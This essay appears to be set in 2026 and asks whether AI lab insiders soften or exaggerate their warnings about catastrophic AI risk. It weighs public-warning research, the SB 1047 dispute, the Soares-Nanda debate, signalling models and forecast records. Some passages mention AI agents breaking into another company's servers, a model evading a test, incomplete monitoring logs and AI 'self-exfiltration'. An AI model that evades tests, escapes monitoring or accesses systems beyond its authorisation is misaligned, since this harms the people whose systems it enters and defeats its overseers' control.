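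Many of them had missed earlier warnings. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 and complained that the company was putting products ahead of safety, his post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got about 1 million views in two days. Coxon's got more than 100 million. Lichtenberg suggests that the public had become readier to listen, partly because of a backlash against data centers that began that spring. A more receptive public could also have made insiders blunter, even if they had learned nothing new and were not copying anyone, because they had less reason to fear sounding like cranks.

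Asking insiders when they became worried won't help much. After the revolutions of 1989, people had reason to claim that they had always opposed the old regime. An AI researcher who kept quiet for years has the opposite incentive, because saying that the Hugging Face attack changed her mind is less embarrassing than admitting she had expected something like it all along.

In 22 of the 2025 interviews, people discussed what would change their minds about whether AI could take over AI research, or what signs of it they were watching for. They mentioned AI completing longer programming tasks without help and making its own discoveries. Both happened within a year, so some of the researchers who sounded calm in 2025 and alarmed in 2026 may have changed their minds for reasons they had given in advance.

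To settle the question, we would need to know what the same people privately believed before April 2026. The best record would be a repeated anonymous survey that asked a lab's staff for their probability of catastrophe. Suppose a lab surveyed the same 100 researchers in January and October. If 40 of them gave a probability above 10 percent both times, while the number saying so in public rose from 2 to 20, most of the new public warnings would have come from people who already held that belief. If the number giving that answer in the survey had instead risen from 10 to 40, new evidence would be the better explanation. Dated messages between colleagues would be the next best record.

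No lab has published a record like this, and I can't put a percentage on each cause from the public evidence. New evidence probably explains much of the increase in worry about AI agents escaping control, while Coxon's post seems to explain why several people spoke in the same week.

### The case for exaggeration

In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely tested the idea that warnings of extinction from AI are a sales pitch by looking at who gave them. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction. Lovely reasoned that if such warnings were good for business, the leaders of the largest technology companies would have given them too, since AI had made those companies far more valuable.

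Most leaders of giant technology companies played down the danger of AI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the fear of an AI overlord was overhyped, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. Among current leaders, only Elon Musk said outright that AI threatened humanity's existence.

Lovely's comparison is good evidence against an industry-wide plan. It is weaker evidence about the labs, because small and large companies need different things. Microsoft had customers to reassure and regulators to placate. OpenAI started as a nonprofit that had to persuade donors and top researchers that its work mattered more than anyone else's, and warning of extinction could help it do that. One reader of Lovely's essay argued that Altman's record looked opportunistic in this way, because he talked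 about extinction when it attracted support and offered reassurance once there were profits to protect.

Altman's statements partly fit that pattern. After warning in 2015 that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, he said in 2023 that he didn't think we would all go extinct, and the only downside he specified in a 2024 essay was disruption to the labor market. Lovely guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015, when he had less to gain from saying it. If so, he later either changed his mind or softened what he said. But in July 2026, with a huge stock offering ahead, Altman told reporters that the industry needed to pace AI development, which is hard to explain as reassurance.

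Lovely also asked an employee of one leading lab whether the founders took the danger seriously. The employee, who had discussed it with nearly everyone relevant "in very private settings," said the concern was usually genuine. Reports of private conversations are the kind of evidence this question requires, but this one comes from a single unnamed person who may have liked the founders.

Anthropic's stock offering provided another test, because investors can sue a company that misleads them. In the prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Risks took up 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, 2026). So Anthropic warned investors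 about extinction, as it had warned the public. But lawyers generally prefer to list too many risks, since a company is more likely to get into trouble for omitting a danger than for listing one that never materializes. The warning therefore shows that Anthropic considered extinction worth disclosing, but not how likely its leaders think it is.

Some critics suspect that the labs exaggerate the danger more to win regulation than to attract money. Slowing everyone down could benefit whoever is ahead, and the July letter asked for tools that governments would need years to build and that would not burden the signers in the meantime. But we would expect a lab with this motive to welcome regulation when it came. The New York legislator Alex Bores, quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside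 audits. If he is right, OpenAI's leaders might be less worried than they sound. They might also believe their warnings and still dislike a particular bill, or want the burden to fall on someone else.

### Who holds back, and about what

The evidence doesn't settle whether executives overstate or understate what they believe. They have openly acknowledged the danger of extinction, but they seldom say how likely they think it is, and outsiders have almost no record of what they say in private. Coxon claims that they choose their phrasing to sound sensible. This is plausible and would explain why their warnings grew milder as their companies grew, but it doesn't show that they think the danger is greater than Amodei's estimate of 25 percent.

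Judging by Neel Nanda's account, safety researchers softened what they told the media, at least in 2025. By September 2026 some of them, especially at Anthropic, were giving alarming numbers under their own names. They probably weren't exaggerating, since researchers speaking anonymously sounded just as worried. They may still be wrong, and people who choose to work on AI safety were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with.

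We know least about the engineers, product managers and salespeople who make up much of a lab's staff. Most did not resign, post about extinction or talk to Axios, and Field's team interviewed only researchers. Some are no doubt frightened and keeping quiet. Others may agree with the skeptics or rarely think about the risks. We can't tell from their silence whether they are afraid or confident.

Insiders' claims about what AI can do are easier to check than their claims about how dangerous it is. A lab has obvious reasons to boast about its models, but customers soon find out whether a released model can do what the company promised. In 2026 the labs had also built models well beyond the ones they were selling, so an outsider who judged by the products would have underestimated what the labs had built. It is much harder to show that an insider who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent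 is exaggerating, or that one who puts it at 3 percent is softening their view.

Companies have been slower to publicize evidence of danger than evidence of ability. Outside researchers told NPR that OpenAI had known about further incidents involving its agents and kept quiet about them. Mowshowitz thought the company's announcement of its GPT-6 Astra model made the safety evidence sound much less alarming than it was. But he worried that its staff wrote it that way because they didn't understand the danger, in which case they were telling the public what they believed.

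## Does blunt warning cost credibility and influence?

Some insiders soften their warnings because they think a milder one will do more good. If Ruth tells the legislator that she puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent, he may decide that she is a crank and ignore what she says about biological weapons too. The argument for moderation has four premises:

- People dismiss extreme claims, along with whoever makes them.
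- A warning that doesn't come true weakens the next one.
- Staff who speak out lose influence inside the lab.
- Modest requests succeed where large ones fail.

If all four claims are true, an insider who badly wants to prevent a catastrophe should often sound less worried than she is. Researchers have tested versions of them, mostly on subjects other than AI.

### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

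About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, so a typical warning is only slightly more likely to come true than Ruth's catastrophe. Forecasters issue the warnings anyway, though they have long worried that false alarms will make people stop listening.

There is some evidence that people discount warnings after false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher share of false alarms, even after they adjusted for the storms' strength and how early the warning came. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 percent more deaths. But they had no data on whether people took shelter. A forecaster in Birmingham, Alabama, where almost 80 percent of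 warnings were false, had no doubt that the false alarms had killed people in 2011, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 residents of counties that had received tornado warnings what they had done, interviewing them within a month of each event. The county's false-alarm rate predicted whether people protected themselves, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. That is odd, because people who have learned to distrust warnings should know that the warnings are often wrong. Perhaps counties with more false alarms also differ in some other way that affects how people respond.

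A larger study found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the Southeast and matched their answers to county records. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took protective action, and those who thought false alarms were more common were, if anything, more likely to do so. However, the average false-alarm rate was about 87 percent, and about 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every recent warning had been false. So few people lived in places with accurate warnings that the study could easily have missed an effect. Trainor and colleagues report that earlier research on hurricanes and floods mostly found no effect either.

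In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, two psychologists at the University of Washington, participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast and advice that was sometimes wrong. Slightly lowering the rate of false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice, but adding the probability of freezing did help. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were more likely to trust and obey a warning that came with a probability.

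Staying quiet can also damage credibility. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and linked lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. If an AI insider sounds calm for years and then an accident happens, people may not believe her when they most need her advice.

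Repeated false alarms probably do some harm, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. It is hard to say how much of this applies to AI. People who heed a tornado warning spend half an hour in a basement and soon learn whether it was right. Ruth's warning might persuade a government to delay a valuable technology for years, and nobody could check it until 2045. The weather experiments suggest that she should still state her number. Saying only "serious risks" would give her little protection, since people can remember that as a false alarm too.

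### The 1976 swine flu campaign

In early 1976 a new influenza virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and infected perhaps 200 others. It resembled the virus that scientists blamed for the pandemic of 1918. Government experts thought another pandemic was possible, but the news sounded much more certain by the time it reached the White House. The health secretary, David Mathews, wrote to the budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. In March, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole country.

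The epidemic never came. The government halted the campaign in December, after more than 40 million people had taken the vaccine, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. Later studies put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 vaccinations. The next administration dismissed David Sencer, the head of the Centers for Disease Control, who had pressed for the campaign.

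Sencer clearly suffered for the warning, but it is less clear whether the public lost trust because the warning failed or because the vaccine injured people. The experts had not been too frank, either. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the next health secretary, found that some experts had privately put the odds of an epidemic as low as 2 percent. Mathews had turned what they called a possibility into a forecast. If they had given him their odds in writing, he might still have recommended making the vaccine, but he could hardly have said that a million people would die.

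The damage also wasn't permanent. When a different swine flu spread in 2009, about 80 million Americans were willing to be vaccinated against it.

### How people react to alarming messages

In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled experiments, mostly on health, with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally changed attitudes and behavior in the intended direction. They found no circumstances in which the messages backfired, and the effect was stronger when people also learned what they could do about the danger.

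A 2011 experiment by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer was an exception. In it, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended either with dire consequences or with possible solutions. The dire ending made students more skeptical of global warming if they strongly believed that the world is just. The study was small, but it suggests that Ruth might do better to mention a remedy when she gives her 20 percent figure.

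She might also worry that admitting uncertainty will make her look uninformed. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Giving a range around a figure reduced trust in it only slightly, and less than saying in words that the figure was uncertain.

Experiments on AI risk itself are scarcer. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three, with 10,800 participants in total, in which people read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms, or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. But Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether a legislator thinks less of a lab employee who says "20 percent" to him directly, which is what Ruth needs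 to know.

### The case for speaking plainly

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, think moderation has already failed. In *Lying is Cowardice, Not Strategy* (2023), they describe a kind of person they kept meeting, who privately wants work on human-level AI to stop but considers that infeasible. This person therefore publicly supports something milder, taking care never to say anything outright false.

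Leahy and Alfour argue that insiders who soften their views in public make everyone else's job harder. When the two called for a halt, politicians and others told them that most people who work on AI safety disagreed. Many of those people were publicly praising responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises certain safeguards before it builds more powerful models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei could then present a halt as the extreme position. In Granovetter's threshold model, a person speaks up only once enough others have, so each person who keeps quiet makes the next less likely to speak.

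Leahy and Alfour admit that an honest speaker will suffer in the short term, but they think a coordinated group would win back more influence than its members lost by being blunt. This is plausible, but their evidence is their own conversations, and nobody can check how many of the people they met really wanted a halt.

Nate Soares goes further and doubts that blunt warnings lose people much credibility or influence. At his dinner in late 2024, the guests raised a worry about nuclear material with an elected official, who replied with a fear of human extinction. In the discussion below the essay, Soares adds that the other guests were surprised and have been blunter at later meetings, with what seem to him good results. He also thinks a substitute warning uses up the meeting and makes it harder to come back a year later with the real one. Ruth's legislator, for example, could fairly ask why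 she hadn't mentioned extinction the first time.

One dinner can't show how officials in general react, and Soares chose to tell this story. His better evidence is the response to a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and Soares reports that five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one said they had no time. Seven is a small number, but he also reports that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. A lab employee has most reason to fear the reactions of those two groups.

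A milder pitch doesn't always attract more people. A campaigner who spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that wants to halt advanced AI, tried to recruit people through their other complaints about AI. The organizers of "Artists Against Generative AI," a Facebook group with some 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. The campaigner now thinks PauseAI should lead with the risk of extinction in everything it does.

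The right approach may also change with time. One commenter on Soares's essay, who had helped write a report on AI risk in 2023, met strong resistance behind the scenes to the words "extinction" and even "AGI." The commenter thinks frankness reduced effectiveness then, but no longer did by 2025.

### What happened to SB 1047

People on both sides of this dispute cite SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophes. The original version would have created a state agency to enforce the rules and let the attorney general sue negligent companies. Legislators then weakened the bill so much that a group that had admired it called it a lapdog in *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog*, published by Tech Policy Press. The bill passed the Assembly 49 to 15 and the Senate 29 to 9, but Governor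 Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

Soares had advised the people drafting the bill to say much more explicitly that AI could cause extinction. A friend of his who helped write it thought the veto proved Soares wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a weaker one might have become law. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He noticed that national politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance talked about AI regulation as a threat to competition, as if AI were an ordinary young industry. He argues that it looks fishy to ask for annual reports if you believe everyone might die. He concedes that he and his friend could each interpret the veto to fit what they already believed.

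The bill's mild wording didn't keep extinction out of the debate. From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI* attacked it as the work of "unscientific Doomer billionaires" who believed in human extinction and were funding one of its sponsors. So the drafters drew some of the criticism an extinction argument would have drawn, without getting to make the argument. But the attack suggests that a more explicit bill would have been an easier target. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, asked Soares who would have switched to supporting a stronger bill, since the companies and investors lobbying against it surely wouldn't have. Soares replied that, as he remembered it, he had expected an explicit bill to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation afterward, though he said this could be hindsight. He and his critics therefore hardly disagree about whether bluntness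 would have gotten the bill signed.

Some of the bill's supporters think its wording had little to do with the veto. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, which draws on anonymous sources among them, blames wealthy opponents to whom Newsom owed favors, such as the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall election. Newsom said that the bill might give the public false confidence because it covered only the largest models. The supporters don't believe him, and they have an interest in an explanation that doesn't fault their strategy. But in a poll whose wording both sides had agreed on, Californians favored the bill by 62 percent to 25. Together with the votes, this shows that the message had persuaded most of the people it needed to, apart from the governor.

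In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which required less of companies. This is better evidence for making modest requests. But SB 53 refers openly to catastrophic risk and to AI escaping human control, so it gives Ruth no reason to leave out her 20 percent when she supports a small bill.

The earlier defeat may even have helped. In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues, 17 percent of students agreed when asked only to take a group of young offenders to the zoo. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly counseling, which everyone refused, 50 percent agreed to the zoo trip. Legislators may respond differently from students asked for a favor, but the experiment suggests that a failed large request doesn't necessarily spoil a smaller one.

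### Soares and Nanda on speaking from inside a lab

In 2025 two writers called on safety-minded lab employees to say publicly if they would prefer a ban on human-level AI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that he would not do so, and he and Soares argued about it at length.

Nanda's first reason was that he disagreed with the message. He thought a ban was politically infeasible and would probably work badly. He also did not think that making AI safe was so hard that every other plan would fail. He asked readers to remember that people may stay silent because they disagree, not because a lab has corrupted them.

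He also thought that even if someone agreed, speaking out would be useless or harmful. If nobody noticed the statement, it would change nothing. If people did notice, senior figures at the lab might start seeing safety researchers as radical troublemakers and stop listening to their requests for a safer training method. He thought this had already happened to some extent after safety staff left OpenAI in several waves.

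Soares answered that officials were confused about whether the danger was real, partly because lab employees never said the world would be better off without the race. He found the argument for hiding one's views to keep influence "not necessarily wrong" but "really sketchy." If everyone at the labs reasons this way, world leaders who look to them for a signal won't see one.

Nanda doubted that a few dozen people speaking out would make a difference. Geoffrey Hinton had already warned the world, the heads of the labs had not asked anyone to stop them, and a handful of safety researchers would only add a few names to one side of a messy disagreement. Nanda would have been shocked if more than 50 of the labs' thousands of employees had called for a halt. Soares thought that even 12 respected people at one lab could change what their colleagues felt able to discuss, and that this would eventually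 make it easier for the lab's leaders to speak.

Nanda replied that in that case they should write an internal memo, which wouldn't embarrass the company. Soares agreed that this was probably even better for researchers without a public profile. The two then disagreed mainly about people who give interviews. Soares wanted these people to mention, briefly and in a friendly tone, that they think the situation is crazy and that stopping would be better, because otherwise listeners hear an hour of cheerful technical talk and conclude that scientists have things under control. Nanda agreed that this was a real drawback but thought it was worth accepting, because a researcher who ignored the company's rules on interviews would soon stop getting permission to give them.

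Soares then argued that a researcher who can't say such a thing should consider leaving. Companies point to their safety research to justify the race, so the people who do that research lend the companies their approval. Nanda doubted that even a mass resignation would stop a lab from using this justification. Many other employees work on getting models to follow instructions, and a company could easily present that work to officials as safety research.

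A former OpenAI researcher who had once agreed with Nanda now sided with Soares. He thought almost everyone in these settings watches what everyone else says, so people who quietly seek influence reinforce the taboo. He believed this had happened in Washington, where the release of ChatGPT displaced the quiet approach. Another participant objected that ChatGPT, as a public demonstration of what AI could do, was a poor example of a few brave people changing minds.

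Neither Soares nor Nanda had much evidence about what happens to staff who speak out. Research on ordinary workplaces gives Nanda some support. Ethan Burris found in 2012 that managers rated employees who challenged existing practices as worse performers than employees whose suggestions supported those practices. However, the Anthropic employee who reported little social penalty for blunt views also called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" in this discussion.

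Leo Gao of OpenAI also wrote openly that racing to build superintelligence before anyone knows how to keep it from killing everyone "seems really bad," and that he wished people could coordinate not to. Two of his OpenAI colleagues disagreed. One opposed a pause but wanted employees to feel free to call for one. The other thought the chance of AI killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was tiny, and was happy to be speeding up its development.

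Readers then argued about what Gao had committed himself to. Nanda pointed out that someone who sees no reason to slow down, because they expect the safety problem to be solved in time, could accept every word. Another reader thought Gao had clearly meant that the race should stop now. Nanda knew that Gao was more alarmed than his sentence suggested. Even a person trying to be frank can end up saying something that people who disagree with him would also say.

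Another participant supported coordination but worried that calling for a pause too early would use up political will. This person had signed a 2023 public letter asking for a six-month pause and now thought it had been premature. One of the writers who had started the debate replied that a statement of belief doesn't have this problem. Campaigners could still quote a different 2023 letter, which had said only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. This seems right, since Ruth can tell the legislator "20 percent" without asking him to do anything this year.

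### When leaving something out is misleading

Even if a milder warning would do more good, it could still be wrong to give it. Leahy and Alfour hold that hiding a belief in a way that predictably leads people to believe something false is lying, whatever the motive. In the most popular reply to their post, a commenter objected that this stretches the word, since most people distinguish lying from leaving something out. The commenter also pointed out that supporting a second-best policy isn't dishonest. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because it might pass, as long as she doesn't pretend that $15 is what she wants.

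The commenter is right about the word, but the moral question doesn't depend on it. Ruth's remark about bioweapons misled the legislator about what worried her most, which he had set aside ten minutes to find out. She could have supported his modest bill and told him in one sentence that her main fear was different. It would be harder to blame her for keeping quiet on a podcast about chip design.

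A company representative's silence can mislead people because not all listeners will follow Nanda's advice to assume that she is holding something back. Nanda knew that some of his own viewers wouldn't, and a legislator meeting a friendly researcher in private has even less reason to.

Softening a warning to make it more effective also has a practical problem, which is that Ruth would have to predict how the legislator will react, how his colleagues will react to him, and how her opponents will respond. She probably can't, and Soares has the same difficulty when he predicts that bluntness will work. But if neither of them can foresee the effects, the case for misleading someone is weak, because the supposed benefits were the only reason to do it.

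### What the fall of 2026 adds

When Jacob Coxon resigned that September and three of his former colleagues at Anthropic backed him, they were about as blunt as Soares could have wanted. Coxon's post reached a very large audience, and members of Congress began to sound more willing to regulate. This is strong evidence that the public doesn't always dismiss extreme claims and that a few insiders can get a hearing.

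This doesn't show that bluntness would have worked earlier. Jan Leike and Mrinank Sharma had also left their labs with public warnings, and far fewer people paid attention. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers, so the public had reasons for alarm besides insiders' warnings. Shlegeris had told Soares in 2025 that opinion in Washington was shifting almost entirely because AI was becoming more capable, and these events fit his explanation at least as well as Soares's.

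They also offer little evidence about influence inside a lab. Evan Hubinger could publicly put the chance of extinction above 10 percent while leading a team at Anthropic, but outsiders can't tell whether executives now listen to him more or less. OpenAI's official reason for dismissing three researchers in October was what they had shared, not their opinions. The July letter didn't call for a halt, so it doesn't refute Nanda's guess about how few employees would call for one.

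Nobody knows yet whether the warnings will make their writers less credible. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2031 arrives without a catastrophe, many people will count that as a false alarm, even though he only said "could." Hubinger gave a probability, and the weather experiments suggest this should help him, but nobody has tested this with a forecast that takes ten years to check.

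## What softening does to collective foresight

If a legislator knew exactly how far Ruth had toned down her warning, he could correct for it and be as well informed as if she had been frank. The argument that softening harms collective foresight therefore needs four premises:

- Insiders know something important that outsiders don't.
- They tell outsiders something milder than they believe.
- Outsiders fail to correct for this.
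- People make worse decisions as a result.

### When listeners can undo the softening

Suppose every insider halves her estimate before speaking in public, and everyone knows it. Ruth believes 20 percent and says 10, so the legislator doubles her figure and recovers her real estimate. If a colleague believes 4 percent and says 2, the legislator can recover that estimate too. People who read a lot of job references make a similar correction once they learn that "adequate" means bad.

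This stops working if the legislator doesn't know the rule. If he takes Ruth's 10 percent literally, he will be half as worried as she is. If he suspects her of doubling her figure to get attention, he will halve it to 5 percent.

It also stops working if there is pooling. Suppose everyone whose estimate is between 2 and 40 percent says "serious risks." Even if the legislator knows this, he can't recover Ruth's number. He can only guess the average estimate among people who use the phrase.

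The economist Stephen Morris makes much the same distinction in *Political Correctness* (2001). He calls it innocuous when speakers avoid certain words but listeners can still work out what they mean. Neel Nanda's term "self-exfiltration" is innocuous in this sense among specialists, who all know it means an AI escaping, but a legislator might not know that.

### Three reassuring statements

Suppose the danger from AI is either high or low, and the legislator at first thinks the two are equally likely. Insiders know which it is. If the danger is low, they all say "low." If it is high, 80 percent of them still say "low" and the rest say "high." The legislator asks three insiders, who each decide independently what to tell him, and all three say "low."

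If the danger is high, the chance that all three experts reassure him is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.512. If the danger is low, they are certain to. After hearing all three, he should therefore still think there is a 0.512 / (0.512 + 1), or about 34 percent, chance that the danger is high and they are all hiding something.

Now suppose he thinks only 20 percent of insiders soften. From the same three statements, he calculates 0.008 / (0.008 + 1), or 0.8 percent, and stops worrying. He reasoned correctly, but he was wrong about how common softening is.

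Whether this error leads to a bad decision depends on what he is deciding. Suppose a precaution would certainly prevent the disaster. If the chance of disaster is 34 percent, the precaution is worth taking when the disaster would cost more than about three times as much as the precaution. At 0.8 percent, the disaster would have to cost more than about 126 times as much. He would take the precaution at either probability if the real ratio were 1,000, and at neither if it were 2. His mistake about softening changes his decision only if the ratio is between about 3 and 126, though that is a wide range.

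The three insiders may also be repeating a line their company gave them. In that case he has in effect heard one statement, and hearing it from ten more employees would give him no further evidence. If the company is as likely to soften as a single insider was, the probability of high danger is 0.8 / 1.8, or 44 percent, which is only slightly lower than his starting estimate.

Softening does damage even when the danger is low, because insiders who are sincerely calm lose credibility when colleagues only pretend to be. When the three insiders truthfully report low danger, a well-informed legislator still can't put the chance of high danger below 34 percent, and he may adopt a precaution he doesn't need. If nobody ever softened, a single report of "low" would have settled the matter.

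So far a single "high" has been conclusive, because nobody says it when the danger is low. But insiders may have reasons to exaggerate, so suppose 10 percent of them say "high" when the danger is low. Since 20 percent say it when the danger is real, hearing one "high" now moves the legislator's odds only from even to two to one. If the exaggerators rise to 20 percent, he learns nothing from a "high," because it is equally likely in both cases. He also learns nothing from a "low," which he would hear from 80 percent of insiders either way. Exaggeration therefore doesn't cancel out softening, and together they can leave him no better informed, even though every insider he meets knows the answer.

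Real insiders don't know whether the danger is high, and some are sincerely mistaken, so their statements are even weaker evidence. The bigger problem for the legislator is that nobody can tell him whether the share who soften what they say is 80 percent or 20 percent.

### Why a well-meaning adviser might mislead

Morris shows that advisers can end up saying nothing useful even if they share the listener's goals. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and will discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is mistaken, only so that he will listen to her later.

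An AI insider might fear looking like an alarmist. Suppose Ruth, an insider, judges correctly whether a danger is high or low 90 percent of the time. A legislator thinks she is equally likely to be honest or an alarmist who would say "high" whatever the evidence. If she says "high," his estimate of the probability that the danger is high rises from 50 percent to only 63. If he had been 90 percent sure of her honesty, it would have risen to 83, so a good reputation matters a lot to her.

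But in Morris's model, her warning damages that reputation whether or not the danger turns out to be real. Alarmists never say "low," so saying it would prove her honest. If she says "high" and the danger is real, his confidence in her honesty falls from 50 percent to 47, because an alarmist would have been right too. If the danger isn't real, it falls to 9 percent.

If Ruth expects to advise the legislator on something more important next year, she has a reason to say "low" now. But the legislator can work this out, so her "low" stops reassuring him. When advisers care enough about their reputations, nothing they say carries any information, which game theorists call a babbling equilibrium. By softening her warning, Ruth loses the influence she was trying to keep.

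In Morris's model, advisers' concern for their reputations can also help listeners. Biased advisers moderate their advice when they have a reputation to lose, and listeners gradually learn whom to trust. Either benefit can outweigh the loss of honest advice, depending on the model's parameters.

In the model, listeners suspect bias in only one direction. But some real outsiders suspect lab employees of hiding the danger, and a warning would improve Ruth's reputation with them. Chen and Ishida, replying to Morris, argue that experts with long careers ahead of them can also gain from saying the unpopular thing, so bluntness isn't necessarily a sign of honesty. A researcher whose followers admire frankness may be under this pressure.

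### When silence gives the answer away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that people with good news will reveal it, and that listeners can then infer the worst about everyone else. Suppose ten labs each got a different score from 1 to 10 on a safety test, and each can publish its score but can't fake it. If no lab publishes, outsiders will assume that each scored about 5.5, so the labs that scored 6 or more publish. The average among the silent labs is now 3, so the ones with 4 and 5 publish too. This continues until only the lab that scored 1 is silent, and outsiders can infer its score.

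For this to work, outsiders must know that a lab has a score, that it could easily publish the score, and that it would be caught if it published a false one. Ruth's 20 percent meets none of these conditions. Nobody can verify a belief, and an insider who gives no number may not have one, or may have signed a contract that forbids her to share it. Because so many insiders have innocent reasons to be silent, outsiders can't tell which ones are silent for other reasons.

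Developers can use commercial secrecy as a similar excuse. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on unpublished data that Anthropic had shared about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, so readers can't assume that the missing evidence is terrible. But METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether its findings depended on it, so readers at least knew that important evidence was missing.

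Information can also go missing when nobody has a motive to hide it. In a 1985 experiment by the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom was clearly the best on all the facts. When every member had read all the facts, most groups chose him. When the researchers split his advantages among the members, so that each knew only a few, fewer than a quarter of the groups did. The members could have pooled what they knew, but Stasser and Titus thought they mostly discussed what they all knew already.

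Something similar could happen when a lab briefs officials. Suppose one employee knows that a model evaded a test, another knows that the monitoring logs are incomplete, and a third knows that the launch date has moved up. None of these facts is very alarming alone, and if the three discuss only what they all know, the officials won't hear any of them. An anonymous survey wouldn't reveal a hidden fear, because nobody has put the facts together and become afraid. The employees may also be right about one another's opinions, so this isn't pluralistic ignorance.

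### Students who thought others might see their answers

Finding out whether real listeners correct for softening takes experiments. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, studied college students in California. He first asked them how much of a $100 prize they would share with Athlete Ally, a group that supports gay and transgender athletes, and then surveyed them on sensitive social and political questions. He told a randomly chosen group that their answers would stay anonymous, and hinted to the others that theirs might not.

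The students answered slightly differently when they thought that others might see their answers. The economists Fradkin and Benzell (2025) put the gap at 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in their podcast *When Humans and Machines Don't Say What They Think*. A shift of 0.15 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile.

The loss of information was much larger. Orlando reports in *Political opinions under pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, that public statements were 30 to 50 percent less informative than private ones. If every student had moved by 0.15 standard deviations, a listener could have subtracted the shift and lost no information. Presumably, some students changed their answers a lot and others not at all, so the same public answer could come from people with quite different views. The average gap between what AI insiders say and what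 they believe could likewise be small while outsiders lose a good deal of information.

Braghieri found that listeners only partly accounted for how much people misreport, so they learned even less from the public answers than an ideal listener would have. This is more surprising than the gap itself, which Benzell called "almost definitionally true."

It is hard to say how well this applies to AI. The students were telling peers about their own attitudes, while Ruth is an expert giving a probability to someone who knows less than she does. The legislator has never worked at a lab and doesn't know what people there are afraid to say, so he may be worse than a student at guessing what she left out, but he can ask her a follow-up question.

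### How the forecasts turned out

Forecasts about AI allow a partial test of the four premises, because many can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public were among those who underestimated AI most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Todd also scored his own forecasts, which were bolder than most people's.

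| What they forecast | Who | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
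| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in math | AI researchers (median) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Company leaders were the main exception. Todd found them slightly too optimistic, and suggests that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

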